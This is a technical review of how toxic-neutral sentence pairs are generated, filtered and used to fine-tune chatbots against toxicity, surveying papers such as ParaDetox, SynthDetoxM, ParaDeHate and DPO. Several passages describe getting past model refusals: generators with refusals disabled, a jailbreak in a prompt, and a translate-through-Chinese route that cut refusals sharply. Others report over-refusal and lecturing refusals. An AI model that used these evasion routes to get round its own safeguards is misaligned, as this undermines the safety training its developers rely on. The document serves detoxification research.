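The method is now mainly of historical interest. It suited GPT-2, which couldn't follow an instruction to be rude, but it requires access to the model's internals and produces only the kind of toxicity that the classifier recognises. This classifier was trained on online comments, and Lee and colleagues found that the tokens it most favoured were almost all obscenities. The toxic continuations of encyclopedia articles therefore probably contain a lot of swearing.

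### Rewriting a neutral sentence offensively

Newer generators can follow an instruction to rephrase a sentence offensively. The two halves then share their content, which makes the toxic one a hard negative, a toxic text as close as possible to its neutral partner in meaning and wording. A model that sees toxic and neutral texts on different topics may learn to avoid the topic instead of the insult. *Contrastive Perplexity for Controlled Generation* (Klein and Nabi, 2024) gives an example that pairs "The essay is total garbage" with "The essay should be improved". Both sentences criticise the essay, so a model trained on them has to learn the difference in tone.

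Klein and Nabi began with neutral sentences from SafeNLP, a version of ToxiGen. They used an uncensored variant of Vicuna-13B, a 2023 chatbot, to write several neutral and several toxic versions of each sentence. Depending on the model they were training, the best mix was five of each, or two or three neutral versions with seven or eight toxic ones. With only one of each, the trained model's toxicity fell much less.

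They see an advantage in using a language model's insults because these expose biases the models already have, which training can then correct. They also acknowledge that the training can't cover insults the generator can't write or happens not to write, and suggest using several generators to reduce the problem.

In *CausalDetox*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used Vicuna-13B to write both halves of the PARATOX dataset. They took 6,514 statements from ToxiGen and 14,200 tweets from Implicit Hate, a collection of veiled hate speech and harmless posts. For each one, whether toxic or not, Vicuna wrote a polite paraphrase and an offensive one. Ideally the two would differ only in toxicity, so that comparing how a model processes them would show which of its components respond to toxicity.

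Llama 2 and Llama 3 often refused to write the offensive paraphrases. Vicuna produced a valid one for 88.4% of the ToxiGen statements and 99.57% of the tweets, and a valid polite one every time. "Valid" excludes only blank, irrelevant and nonsensical answers, so a barely rude paraphrase would still count as offensive. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that one model's paraphrases may not capture the diversity of human writing.

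Vicuna failed more often on ToxiGen, and the paper suggests this may be because ToxiGen's toxic statements are more explicit and aggressive. The paper's figures don't support this explanation. A toxicity classifier gave the ToxiGen material an average score of 0.33 and the tweets 0.41, and hardly any ToxiGen statements contain swear words.

### Catching a chatbot's own insults

Zhang and colleagues gave their chatbots ToxiGen statements to continue, without telling them to be offensive. When a continuation was toxic, they had the same chatbot correct it.

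1. The chatbot continues thousands of statements and then picks out the toxic expressions in its own output. The words it picks out most often form its signal list.
2. The chatbot begins a new continuation. Whenever it writes a word from the signal list, it has to judge whether the text so far is toxic. This is the semantic check.
3. If the text is toxic, the chatbot rewrites it. The researchers store the two versions as a pair, and the chatbot carries on from the clean one.

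The signal list saves computing time, because the chatbot would otherwise have to judge its text after every word. The number of pairs depends largely on the list's length. From 6,000 prompts, Llama 3.1 8B produced 1,383 pairs with a list of five words, 7,520 with fifty and 11,423 with a hundred. One continuation can yield several pairs if the chatbot keeps producing offensive text. Zhang and colleagues chose fifty words as a compromise between thoroughness and computing time. Even then, processing 3,000 prompts took between 3 and 11 hours, depending on the model.

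The list of signal words is crude. For two of the four chatbots, the top five included "not", because the researchers split flagged phrases such as "not capable of being civilized" into single words. The semantic check can dismiss such false alarms, but it runs only on text that contains a listed word, so it misses veiled insults without one. The method also depends on chatbots that recognise toxicity. Llama 3.1 8B did this well on ToxiGen, missing none of the toxic statements and wrongly flagging 1.1% of the harmless ones, compared with 53% for its base version.

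The signal lists suggest how a chatbot's offensive text differs from a person's. "Lazy", "stupid" and "hate" were among the top five words for all four chatbots, while the five most common toxic terms in the human half of ParaDetox are all obscenities. Part of the difference comes from the prompts, since a chatbot given a stereotype about a minority to continue will tend to write another stereotype.

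Much of this work shares that limitation. Klein and Nabi, Wang and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues all drew on ToxiGen, so their pairs largely concern the same 13 groups and derive from sentences that GPT-3 wrote by 2022. Their results may not hold for the swearing and personal insults that make up much of ParaDetox.

### Machine-written insults against real ones

Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025) make the most direct comparison with abuse written by humans, in *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*. All three had worked on PseudoParaDetox, in which Llama 3 wrote the neutral half of each pair. In this paper, they had language models write the toxic half instead.

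The researchers used five models with refusals disabled: two sizes each of Llama 3 and Qwen3, and Cogito v1, a small model that can reason before it answers. They gave each model a few examples and instructed it to write a toxic version of a neutral sentence with the same meaning, adding profanity where possible. They also chose a sampling setting to make the output more varied.

Some of the neutral sentences came from ParaDetox, so the generator had to put an insult back into a sentence that a crowd worker had cleaned up. The others were negative sentences from SST-2, a collection of film reviews. People wrote all the neutral sentences, and only the toxic ones were synthetic. Pletenev and colleagues trained a copy of BART-large on each of the ten resulting datasets and another on the original ParaDetox pairs, then tested all eleven models on ParaDetox's test sentences.

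| Neutral sentences | Who wrote the toxic half | Distinct insults | STA | SIM | FL | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaDetox | People | 390 | 0.889 | 0.634 | 0.865 | 0.481 |
| ParaDetox | Llama 3 8B | 342 | 0.827 | 0.620 | 0.854 | 0.434 |
| ParaDetox | Llama 3 70B | 293 | 0.850 | 0.634 | 0.844 | 0.451 |
| ParaDetox | Qwen3 8B | 320 | 0.794 | 0.645 | 0.847 | 0.428 |
| ParaDetox | Qwen3 32B | 367 | 0.863 | 0.623 | 0.854 | 0.455 |
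| ParaDetox | Cogito v1 8B | 310 | 0.868 | 0.619 | 0.862 | 0.459 |
| SST-2 | Llama 3 8B | 353 | 0.864 | 0.481 | 0.764 | 0.322 |
| SST-2 | Llama 3 70B | 326 | 0.826 | 0.559 | 0.794 | 0.362 |
| SST-2 | Qwen3 8B | 363 | 0.812 | 0.544 | 0.800 | 0.349 |
| SST-2 | Qwen3 32B | 386 | 0.868 | 0.490 | 0.787 | 0.338 |
| SST-2 | Cogito v1 8B | 371 | 0.875 | 0.472 | 0.801 | 0.334 |

The rewriter trained on real insults had the highest J. J was 5% to 11% lower for the rewriters trained on ParaDetox sentences with machine-written insults, and 25% to 33% lower for those trained on SST-2 sentences. On the ParaDetox sentences, larger versions of Llama 3 and Qwen3 did better than smaller ones, but the small Cogito model did best.

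Pletenev and colleagues also describe a "human evaluation", but the judge was GPT-4.1. In every comparison, it chose the rewriter trained on real insults more often, in 51% to 62% of decisions excluding ties. A share of 51% is close to chance, so this adds little to the automatic scores.

### Does a small vocabulary explain the gap?

The researchers blame what they call the lexical diversity gap: language models use too few different insults and repeat some of them too often. The counts do show a gap, with 390 distinct insults in the human data and between 293 and 386 in the synthetic datasets. Qwen3 32B used "f***ing" 15,413 times, while the most common toxic word in the human data appears 6,080 times. In one real comment from ParaDetox, the swearing is part of a joke: "i would vote the s**t out of you". For a similar sentence, a model included a swear word but no joke: "I would f***ing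 cast my vote for you".

The prompt may explain part of this, since it explicitly asked for profanity. The raw counts also depend on how many sentences each dataset contains, which the paper doesn't report. Some generators were less lopsided. Among the five most common toxic terms, the top one accounts for 56% of uses in the Qwen3 32B data, but 41% in the Llama 3 8B data and 42% in the human data. Although the Llama 3 8B data was about as even as the human data, rewriters trained on it still scored lower than those trained on human insults.

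The table doesn't support Pletenev and colleagues' claim of a clear correlation between the variety of insults and the quality of the rewriter. Across the five synthetic datasets based on ParaDetox, the correlation between distinct insults and J is about −0.06. Adding the human dataset raises it to about 0.5, so the apparent trend depends on that one dataset. Across all ten synthetic datasets, the correlation is about −0.62, so more varied insults went with worse rewriters.

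The correlation is negative because every generator used more distinct insults on SST-2 than on ParaDetox, and the rewriters trained on the SST-2 data all did worse. They removed toxicity about as well as the ParaDetox rewriters, but they preserved less of the meaning, with a SIM of 0.472 to 0.559 compared with 0.619 to 0.645, and were somewhat less fluent. A shortage of insults should lower STA rather than SIM, because the rewriter would fail to recognise unfamiliar insults and leave them in.

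There are better explanations for the SST-2 results. Pletenev and colleagues suggest that adding toxicity to an already negative sentence distorts its meaning, so the pair no longer shows how to preserve meaning. The mismatch in subject matter may also hurt, since the rewriter learns to produce sentences from film reviews but then has to clean up comments from Reddit and Twitter. The experiment can't separate these two effects.

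The vocabulary explanation is more plausible for the ParaDetox-based datasets. Their rewriters kept meaning almost as well as the one trained on real insults and fell behind mainly on non-toxicity, with an average STA of 0.84 against 0.89. They also left between 36 and 45 distinct insults in the test sentences, compared with 34. But the number left was almost unrelated to the number in the training data, although five datasets of fairly similar variety can't rule out a modest effect. A better test would be to restrict the human data to fewer distinct insults and see whether the score falls.

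The human data also had an advantage unrelated to variety. Its insults came from the same platforms as the test insults, and the same crowdsourcing project supplied the rewrites. Some of the gap may therefore reflect familiarity with ParaDetox rather than human insults being better in general. Real insults from another website would make a fairer test.

These results all concern rewriters, which must handle whatever people post, whereas a chatbot only has to avoid the offensive replies it would otherwise produce. If those replies are repetitive, a repetitive set of toxic texts may represent them quite well. This is a reason to prefer pairs made from the chatbot's own output when training it.

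### Do several generators give more variety?

Machine-written text tends to be uniform on other subjects too. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, gave twelve language models a set of general questions and tasks that people had already answered. They scored the variety of the answers from 0 to 100, with higher scores for answers that shared fewer word sequences with the others. The human answers scored 89.2 and the synthetic ones 79.6. The human collection also gained new words much faster than the synthetic one as both grew. Large models did not give more varied answers than small ones.

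A richer vocabulary doesn't necessarily make a model write more like a person. *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (2025) compared four ChatGPT models with 240 human writers on six measures, including how evenly a text uses its words. The models differed significantly from people on all six, and two newer models, o4-mini and GPT-4.5, differed most. Yet GPT-4.5 was more lexically diverse than the older models, even though it wrote less. This result is another reason to be careful with a simple count of insults.

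Mixing generators helps to some extent. Schaffelder and Gatt fine-tuned Llama models on answers from either one model or several. The models trained on the mixture were better at predicting human text and kept more variety in their own output. The training answers were ordinary ones, not insults, and Pletenev and colleagues never combined their generators' output, so it is unclear whether a mixture would have closed the gap in their experiment.

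*PersonaHate* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent attempt to diversify machine-written hate. The researchers had each of eight generators write in the voices of 2,285 characters. GPT-4o inferred just over half of these characters from hateful posts on 4chan, and the rest came from a general collection of invented people. To avoid near-duplicates, the researchers repeatedly picked the character least similar to those already chosen.

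Both measures increased variety. When GPT-4o mini wrote in character, the average distance in meaning between its texts rose from 0.42 to 0.58, where 0 would mean all the texts had the same meaning. The generators also complemented each other. Claude 3 Haiku refused most requests and wrote only 2.4% of the texts, but its texts were the closest match for 5.8% of the combined range of meanings.

It is harder to say whether the insults themselves became more varied, because half the prompts asked for positive views and a panel of six automatic judges classified only 13.9% of the 791,283 texts as hate speech. The 4chan characters produced hate more often than the general ones but used fewer different words (2,847 per thousand texts, compared with 3,412). Greater variety may therefore come partly from less hateful text.

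Human annotators judged 59% of a sample from PersonaHate to be human-written and rated the sample 4.06 out of 5 for naturalness, compared with 4.47 for real posts. A larger share of ToxiGen's statements passed as human-written, but they are shorter, and its annotators were judging AI text before ChatGPT existed. PersonaHate is meant for training hate speech classifiers and contains no toxic-neutral pairs, but a project that needs toxic halves could borrow its methods.

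### Can the data be misused?

Anyone can use the pairs in reverse to train a rewriter that adds insults or a chatbot that prefers the toxic reply. Many researchers have still published their material. Lee and colleagues released their pairs. Pletenev and colleagues released their code for generating toxic text and warned that others could abuse the technique for disabling a model's refusals.

The usual defence is that the benefits outweigh the risk of misuse. *Learning from the Worst* (2020), which introduced a dataset of hate speech written by paid annotators, acknowledges that someone could train a hate speech generator on it, but considers the risk small and the scientific and social benefits larger. Hartvigsen and colleagues argue that ignoring the possibility of misuse won't make it go away, and that better classifiers will help the groups under attack. *ToxSyn-PT* (2025), which presents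 a synthetic Portuguese dataset, more cautiously recommends that a multidisciplinary team check any application before people use it.

The defence is fairly convincing for ordinary swearing and abuse, because a malicious user hardly needs the datasets. The web is full of real insults, and *Exploring responsible applications of Synthetic Data to advance Online Safety Research* (2024) notes that one researcher had already trained a text generator on 4chan. New abuse is also cheap to produce, since generating all of PersonaHate took about $120 in fees to AI companies and around 40 hours on a graphics processor.

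Veiled hate is a harder case. Hartvigsen and colleagues showed that ALICE can produce statements that get past five existing toxicity classifiers. Further training on ToxiGen improved two of those classifiers. But ALICE could also help someone spread hate that moderators' software doesn't catch, at least until the software improves.

Some projects now restrict access to their data. *ALTO* (2026), a corpus of gender-based online abuse from Africa and the Levant, requires users to agree to its intended purpose before downloading it and forbids them to train harmful generative models on it. Its Creative Commons licence otherwise allows almost any reuse with credit, so the ban depends largely on users keeping their word. There is no agreed standard for such controls, and each organisation decides for itself what to release.

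## How are refusals, copies and bad rewrites filtered out?

Every generator produces some useless pairs, so developers automatically filter its output before training, usually with a toxicity classifier and a measure of similarity in meaning. These checks catch most refusals and unchanged copies, but subtler faults are harder to detect. When three people reviewed a Korean dataset that a language model had already filtered, only about two thirds of the pairs passed all three reviewers. Filtering also removes much of the worst hate speech, and the classifier's mistakes carry over into the finished dataset.

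### What can go wrong with a pair

When a generator rewrites a toxic sentence, the result can fail in six main ways.

| Fault | What the generator returns | What catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | An apology instead of a rewrite | A refusal classifier, or low similarity to the original |
| Unchanged copy | The toxic sentence again, or nearly so | A toxicity classifier, or a count of shared characters |
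| Leftover toxicity | A rewrite that still contains an insult | A toxicity classifier |
| Lost meaning | A polite sentence that says something else | A similarity score, or a language model acting as judge |
| Wrong language | A Russian sentence with a Chinese word in it | A search for characters from the wrong script |
| Nothing but insult | An invented polite sentence, because the original had no other content | A detector trained for such cases, or a person |

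Some refusals are only partial. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (Im, Yuan and Färber, 2026) also counts a reply as a refusal if it rewrites the sentence but adds a moral lecture. A similarity score may miss these replies because they still contain the rewrite. The researchers used Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, to find both kinds of refusal. On 200 outputs, its labels matched one human annotator's 83.5% of the time, while two human annotators agreed 94.5% of the time.

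Simple rules work for the more mechanical faults. Dang and D'Elia (2025), in *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025*, describe a rewriter for a competition in 15 languages. To remove near-copies, they discarded any pair in which at least 90% of all the five-character sequences appeared in both sentences. They also deleted any Hinglish pair containing a character from the Hindi script, because people usually write Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, in Latin letters.

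Cleaning reduced the number of pairs from 21,659 to 17,795. It removed 34% of the pairs in the six languages that needed machine translations of existing pairs, and 1% in the other nine. The check for preserved meaning is hard to interpret because the paper uses J for both the check's threshold and character overlap. Taken literally, the rules for meaning and overlap would together keep only translated pairs with an overlap between 0.85 and 0.90.

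### How SynthDetoxM picks the best of nine rewrites

Moskovskiy and colleagues filtered SynthDetoxM both before and after generation.

1. **Choosing toxic sentences.** They split the human-labelled comments into sentences and dropped any sentence in which Perspective API found no toxic passage. They also set a minimum classifier score, which was 0.5 for Russian, 0.3 for German and Spanish, and 0.25 for French. For Russian, they kept only texts of 5 to 30 words.
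2. **Removing refusals.** Nine models rewrote the sentences, and a small classifier looked for refusals. The researchers had trained it on real users' requests to chatbots, for which Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B wrote both ordinary answers and polite refusals.
3. **Requiring a large drop in toxicity.** A rewrite had to be at most half as toxic as the original. If T is the toxicity score, x the original and y the rewrite, the rule is (T(x) − T(y)) / T(x) ≥ 0.5. A sentence scoring 0.8 therefore needs a rewrite scoring 0.4 or less.
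4. **Ranking the candidates.** They multiplied each rewrite's non-toxicity (STA) by its similarity to the original (SIM) and kept the highest-scoring ones.

Multiplying the scores penalises both copies and refusals, as these invented figures show.

| Candidate | STA | SIM | STA × SIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged copy | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Refusal | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Good rewrite | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.72 |

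The product doesn't measure fluency, and it is a weak check on whether a rewrite is in the right language. Moskovskiy and colleagues noticed that Qwen 2.5 occasionally put Chinese into its rewrites, and they give this as a reason for strict ranking. But they calculate SIM with LaBSE, which is built to give sentences with the same meaning similar scores whatever their language. A Chinese word with the right meaning might therefore lower a rewrite's score very little. Searching for Chinese characters would be more reliable for catching this.

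The ranking was also much stricter in some languages than in others. The paper's counts of winning rewrites per model add up to 5,826 in Spanish and 4,310 in French, exactly the number of toxic sentences the researchers started with in each language. Apparently every sentence kept one winner, and most of the selection happened when the researchers cut each language to 4,000 pairs. This cut removed three quarters of the Russian sentences but only 7% of the French ones. The French pairs have the lowest average STA × SIM, 0.624, compared with 0.675 to 0.681 in the other languages.

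Some toxicity remained in the rewrites, mostly in German. A search for listed toxic words found 4,467 in the Russian originals and 14 in the rewrites, but 323 in the German originals and 102 in the rewrites. The German list has only 247 entries, so the search probably missed other toxic words.

### Choosing the examples for the prompt

Moskovskiy and colleagues used a formula to rank the human-written pairs for their prompts. For a toxic sentence x and its neutral version y, it is:

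Score(x, y) = 1 − [(1 − STA(x)) / (1 − STA(y))] × (1 − SIM(x, y))

This formula makes sense only if STA means toxicity, although elsewhere in the paper it means non-toxicity. Suppose a rewrite lowers toxicity from 0.9 to 0.1 and has a similarity of 0.8. The score is then 1 − (0.1 / 0.9) × 0.2, or 0.978. If STA meant non-toxicity, the same pair would score −0.8, and a rewrite that stayed toxic would score higher.

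Even when read correctly, the formula favours light edits. An unchanged copy gets a perfect score of 1, because its similarity is 1 and the second part of the formula becomes zero. Copies are unlikely among pairs written by people, but a rewrite that leaves most of the toxicity in place can also score high. If toxicity falls only from 0.9 to 0.7 and similarity is 0.95, the score is 0.983, slightly better than for the much less toxic rewrite above.

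### ParaDeHate: the generator checks its own work

Yuan and colleagues built ParaDeHate the same way as ParaDetox-LLM, using GPT-4o mini both to rewrite the texts and to check the rewrites. They collected 11,905 posts from four hate speech datasets, removed links and replaced usernames with a standard tag. Half of the posts came from CreHate, a dataset with annotators in five regions, and the researchers used only the CreHate posts that were labelled as hate speech in all five.

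GPT-4o mini rewrote each post. If it refused, the researchers tried again with a longer prompt about respectful communication. GPT-4o mini then checked whether the rewrite meant the same as the original and whether it was still toxic. Only pairs that passed both checks entered the dataset.

To test these judgments, Yuan and colleagues compared them with automatic scores on the ParaDetox sentences. They counted a pair as having the same meaning if its similarity was above 0.70, and a rewrite as non-toxic if a classifier scored its toxicity below 0.9. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two judges would reach by chance:

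κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Two judges who each approve 90% of pairs would agree on 82% of them by chance. If they agree on 92%, kappa is (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.56.

GPT-4o mini reached a kappa of 0.55 for meaning and 0.72 for toxicity, which Yuan and colleagues call moderate and substantial agreement. These figures are weaker support than they sound because they measure agreement between two automatic judges. The researchers also chose the two cut-offs after looking at samples, and the toxicity cut-off of 0.9 is lenient, since a rewrite that scores 0.85 still counts as clean. Agreement on ParaDetox also doesn't guarantee agreement on hate speech.

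### Did the later checks reject anything?

The published figures for ParaDeHate suggest that only refusals were filtered out, not copies or bad rewrites. Of the 11,905 posts, 4,103 initially met with refusals, and the second prompt recovered 474 of these. That leaves 11,905 − 4,103 + 474 = 8,276 posts with a rewrite, which is exactly the number of pairs in the dataset.

Yuan and colleagues don't explain this. The checks probably ran, because the project used about 1,600 input tokens per post (19.2 million in total), and even the longer rewriting prompt takes only a few hundred. GPT-4o mini may have approved everything it wrote, or the 4,103 "refusals" may include rewrites that failed a check.

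If GPT-4o mini did approve everything, the checks were too lenient. A separate classifier still flagged about 2% of the rewrites as toxic. Across the whole dataset, the rewrites' average similarity to the originals was only 0.74, so many pairs probably fell below 0.70, the researchers' cut-off for ParaDetox. However, the researchers calculated the two figures with different similarity models. A different model as judge, or a person reading a few hundred pairs, would have made the checks more convincing.

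### Sentences that contain nothing but an insult

ParaDetox workers could mark a sentence as impossible to rewrite, but automatic pipelines often have no real equivalent of this option. Moskovskiy and colleagues' rule about halving toxicity only tests whether the rewrite is less toxic, although they describe it as a test of whether a sentence can be detoxified. "Have a nice day" would pass this test as a rewrite of almost any insult, and only the similarity score could exclude it.

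Khondaker, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan (2024) had earlier trained a detector for this problem. Their paper, *A Framework for Detoxification with Explanations*, introduced DetoxLLM, a rewriter that also explains why a text is toxic. They took toxic and harmless texts from ten datasets, covering sites from Wikipedia to the white supremacist forum Stormfront. The June 2023 version of ChatGPT rewrote each toxic text as neutral and each harmless text as toxic. The prompt included a jailbreak, wording designed to get around the model's safety training.

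Khondaker and colleagues kept pairs in which the neutral half had lost the original meaning. They had ChatGPT label whether the two sentences in each pair had the same meaning, then trained BERT, a small language model, to predict these labels. When DetoxLLM rewrites a sentence, the trained BERT model compares the two versions, and the user is warned if the meaning seems to have changed.

The test set combined human-written ParaDetox pairs with DetoxLLM's rewrites of sentences that ParaDetox workers had marked as impossible to detoxify. The detector classified 82.7% correctly, a small improvement over the 79.3% scored by the best general-purpose paraphrase detector. The test may also have been too easy. People had written all the faithful rewrites, usually by changing a word or two, and a model had written all the others, so a detector could score well just by measuring how much of the wording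 had changed.

### How many bad pairs get through?

*K/DA* (Jeon, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) describes a Korean dataset that other researchers later checked by hand. GPT-4 Turbo rewrote neutral sentences to make them offensive, using current slang from online forums. It made five attempts at each sentence, with zero to nine forum comments in the prompt. Sometimes it answered the sentence instead of rewriting it, changed the subject or wrote something inoffensive.

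GPT-4 Turbo then filtered its own output, and the results depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. When the researchers asked whether an attempt kept the original context or instead answered or criticised the sentence, 48% of attempts passed. The average score for consistent meaning, also from GPT-4 Turbo, rose from 3.80 to 4.18 out of 5. Another prompt offered only two categories, an answer to the sentence or an arbitrary connection with it. The average score fell to 3.48 because GPT-4 Turbo had no category for faithful rewrites and misclassified many as answers.

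A second filter checked for veiled offence and slang. The researchers chose a version that kept 63% of attempts, while the strictest kept 3%. They compared GPT-4 Turbo's decisions with those of 15 people on 100 pairs per filter and found 86% agreement on meaning and 90% on offensiveness.

The later check, in *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), was less favourable. The team wanted to reuse K/DA, so three native speakers independently reviewed all 7,555 pairs. All three accepted 5,160 of them (68%). They found "neutral" sentences that were already rude or sarcastic, "toxic" ones that weren't offensive, unintelligible text, and pairs with the toxic and neutral sentences swapped.

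Some of the remaining 32% were still useful. The reviewers applied ten criteria, including some that K/DA's filters weren't designed to enforce, such as removing real people's names and near-duplicates. If the reviewers rejected a neutral sentence, they also removed every pair that used it. But K/DA's filters focused on the generated toxic sentences, and several of the faults were in neutral sentences taken from an existing collection.

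### The hardest hate speech drops out

Refusals remove some kinds of hate speech more than others. Im and colleagues gave nine models a one-line instruction to detoxify texts from three English datasets. The models fully or partially refused between 3% and 32% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. The refused texts were generally more toxic than average, but swearing was not the main trigger. In HateXplain, which had the highest refusal rates and the most references to social groups, only about 20% of the refused texts contained swear words.

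For each kind of target, the researchers divided its share of the refused texts by its share of the whole dataset. A ratio above 1 means models refused such texts disproportionately often. The ratio was 1.63 for nationality, 1.49 for religion and 1.36 for political ideology, but 0.81 for gender and sex. A dataset built from the remaining texts would contain too few examples of hate based on nationality or religion.

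ParaDeHate lost 3,629 posts (30% of the total) to refusals. Yuan and colleagues suggest that these posts may be meaningless or too toxic to rewrite. That is probably true of some, but Im and colleagues later showed that many refusals are avoidable. They translated HateXplain posts into Chinese, had GPT-4o mini rewrite them, and translated the results back into English, which reduced refusals from 11.8% to 1.1%.

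Going through Chinese may lose some meaning, however. The final rewrites had an average similarity of 0.35 to the originals, on a scale where unrelated sentences score about 0 and identical ones score 1. Im and colleagues suspect that models refuse less in Chinese because they are worse at recognising harmful Chinese text, which makes the method awkward to rely on.

### The data inherits the classifier's mistakes

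Khondaker and colleagues filtered DetoxLLM's data with six toxicity classifiers, each trained on a different dataset. They kept a pair only if at least one classifier flagged the toxic version and none flagged the neutral one. They chose this strict rule because users of one site may find a text offensive when users of another don't. But a single classifier's mistake is enough to reject a clean sentence. If each classifier wrongly flagged 5% of clean sentences, independently of the others, the six together would reject 26%.

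The filter removed 28% of DetoxLLM's pairs. It removed 49% of those based on HateCheck, a set of sentences written to expose the weaknesses of hate speech classifiers, and 15% to 34% of those from each of the other sources. It was therefore most likely to remove the pairs that were hardest for classifiers to judge, even though one of the six classifiers had been trained on HateCheck.

Filters can also wrongly flag human rewrites as toxic. One of the Russian examples that Moskovskiy and colleagues put in their prompts replaces a demand to impale somebody's husband with "Her hubby needs to be severely punished". Perspective API gave this version a toxicity score of 0.029, but the classifier used to evaluate the trained rewriters gave it 0.988, so a filter using that classifier would have rejected it.

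Dialect and mentions of minorities are a particular concern because of the classifier bias that Gehman and colleagues warned about. Im and colleagues cite earlier work in which detoxification systems performed worse on African American English and other minority dialects. A biased classifier may select harmless dialect sentences as toxic, then reject polite rewrites that keep the dialect. A model trained on the resulting pairs could learn that standard English is part of being polite.

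Generators can have the same effect without a classifier. A tweet in ParaDeHate ends "Handle yo own s**t", and GPT-4o mini's version ends "Focus on your own issues." The rewrite had to remove the swear word, but it didn't have to change "yo" to "your". This single example doesn't show how common the problem is.

Developers can reduce false alarms by checking uncertain cases a second time. *CuratorKIT* (2026) describes a filtering tool that accepts texts with a toxicity score below 0.1, rejects those above 0.5, and can send the rest to a language model for a second opinion. For medical, legal or social science texts, it recommends raising the lower limit to 0.2, because such texts often discuss sensitive subjects without being toxic. The second opinion helps only with scores between the two limits, so a harmless sentence with a score of 0.988 would still be rejected.

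## How is a chatbot fine-tuned on the pairs?

Developers can fine-tune a chatbot on the filtered dataset in three main ways. The simplest is to train it to imitate only the neutral texts. DPO uses both texts in each pair and widens the gap between their probabilities. Contrastive perplexity, Klein and Nabi's method, separates a group of neutral paraphrases from a group of offensive ones. Their experiments suggest that a model needs both kinds of text, because it repeated offensive prompts when trained only on neutral text and wrote gibberish when trained only on toxic text.

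Each method lowers a loss, a number that measures how far the model is from what the developers want. After every batch of examples, a program adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce the loss. The methods differ in how they calculate the loss.

A model's probability for a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. This product is tiny for any ordinary sentence, so the calculations use its natural logarithm, called the log-probability, which is zero or negative. If the log-probability rises by 1, the reply becomes 2.7 times as likely, and if it falls by 6, the reply becomes about 400 times less likely.

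### Imitating the neutral half

Imitation, or supervised fine-tuning, continues the next-token training that the model had in pre-training, but on neutral replies only:

loss = −Σ ln p(tokenᵢ | prompt, earlier tokens)

Suppose a neutral reply has three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8. The loss is 0.69 + 1.61 + 0.22 = 2.53. If training raises the second probability to 0.4, the loss falls to 1.83. Xu and colleagues trained their chatbot this way on abusive messages whose replies had been replaced.

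Imitating the neutral sentences makes no use of the toxic ones and can even make them more likely. In one ParaDetox pair, "so why would anyone believe this moron?" becomes "so why would anyone believe this person?" Suppose that imitating the neutral version raises the probability of the shared opening from 0.001 to 0.01. At the last word, "person" rises from 0.3 to 0.5 and "moron" falls from 0.1 to 0.05. The neutral sentence is now ten times as likely as the toxic one, up from three times, but the toxic sentence is also five times as likely as it was before, because the opening became ten times as likely while the probability of "moron" only halved.

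Preference training usually starts with imitation, as Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) explain in *Unintentional Unalignment*. In this first step, the model may imitate the preferred replies from the same pairs. *Large Language Model Detoxification* follows this order, with instruction tuning and then DPO, and reports the largest reduction in toxicity after DPO.

### The CRINGE loss, an early way to use toxic text

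Before DPO, researchers already had ways to train on examples of what a model should not write. One was the unlikelihood loss, which penalises each token of a toxic text according to its probability:

loss = −ln(1 − p(toxic token))

This pushes the toxic token down without specifying which token should replace it. Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The Cringe Loss*, added a replacement. For each token in a toxic text, a program samples an alternative from the model's own most likely predictions at that point. Training then raises the alternative's score, s⁺, relative to the toxic token's score, s⁻:

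loss = ln(1 + exp(s⁻ − s⁺))

A model gives each possible next word a raw score, then converts the scores into probabilities. If "moron" scores 5 and the sampled alternative "friend" scores 4, the loss is 1.31. Once training has lowered the score of "moron" to 3, the loss is 0.31. The model learns from neutral texts by imitating them in the ordinary way, and developers multiply the loss for this imitation by a weight and add it to the first loss.

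The method doesn't need pairs, since the toxic and neutral texts can come from different conversations. Without pairs, though, the better word has to be sampled from the model's own predictions. If the other likely predictions are also insults, the sampled word may be one of them, and training will make the model more likely to use it.

Adolphs and colleagues also repeated the process. They trained the model, had it write new replies to the training prompts, and used a classifier to label those replies positive or negative. They then added the labelled replies to the data and trained again. Two rounds were enough for a significant improvement. Zhang and colleagues' method of catching a chatbot's own insults is similar, except that the chatbot also writes the neutral version.

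### How DPO uses a pair

Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the older approach, developers train a separate reward model to predict which replies people prefer, then train the chatbot to earn high rewards. DPO trains the chatbot directly on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, without a reward model. With toxic-neutral pairs, developers also don't need people to pick the better reply, because the neutral one is always preferred.

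*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) derives the loss from the goal of the older approach in five steps. In the formulas, x is the prompt, y is a reply, y⁺ is the neutral reply, and y⁻ is the toxic reply.

1. **State the goal.** The chatbot π should earn a high reward r without moving far from the reference model π_ref, usually a frozen copy of the chatbot from before this training. Developers therefore maximise the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the two models' probabilities differ. A larger β keeps the chatbot closer to the reference.
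2. **Solve it.** The ideal chatbot multiplies the reference model's probability for each reply by a factor that grows with the reward: π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x). Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Calculating it would mean adding up a term for every possible reply, which is impractical.
3. **Turn the formula round.** The reward can now be written in terms of the two models: r(x,y) = β ln[π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β ln Z(x).
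4. **Compare two replies.** A standard model of preferences, named after Bradley and Terry, makes the probability that y⁺ beats y⁻ depend only on the difference between their rewards: σ(r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Both rewards contain the same β ln Z(x), so it cancels.
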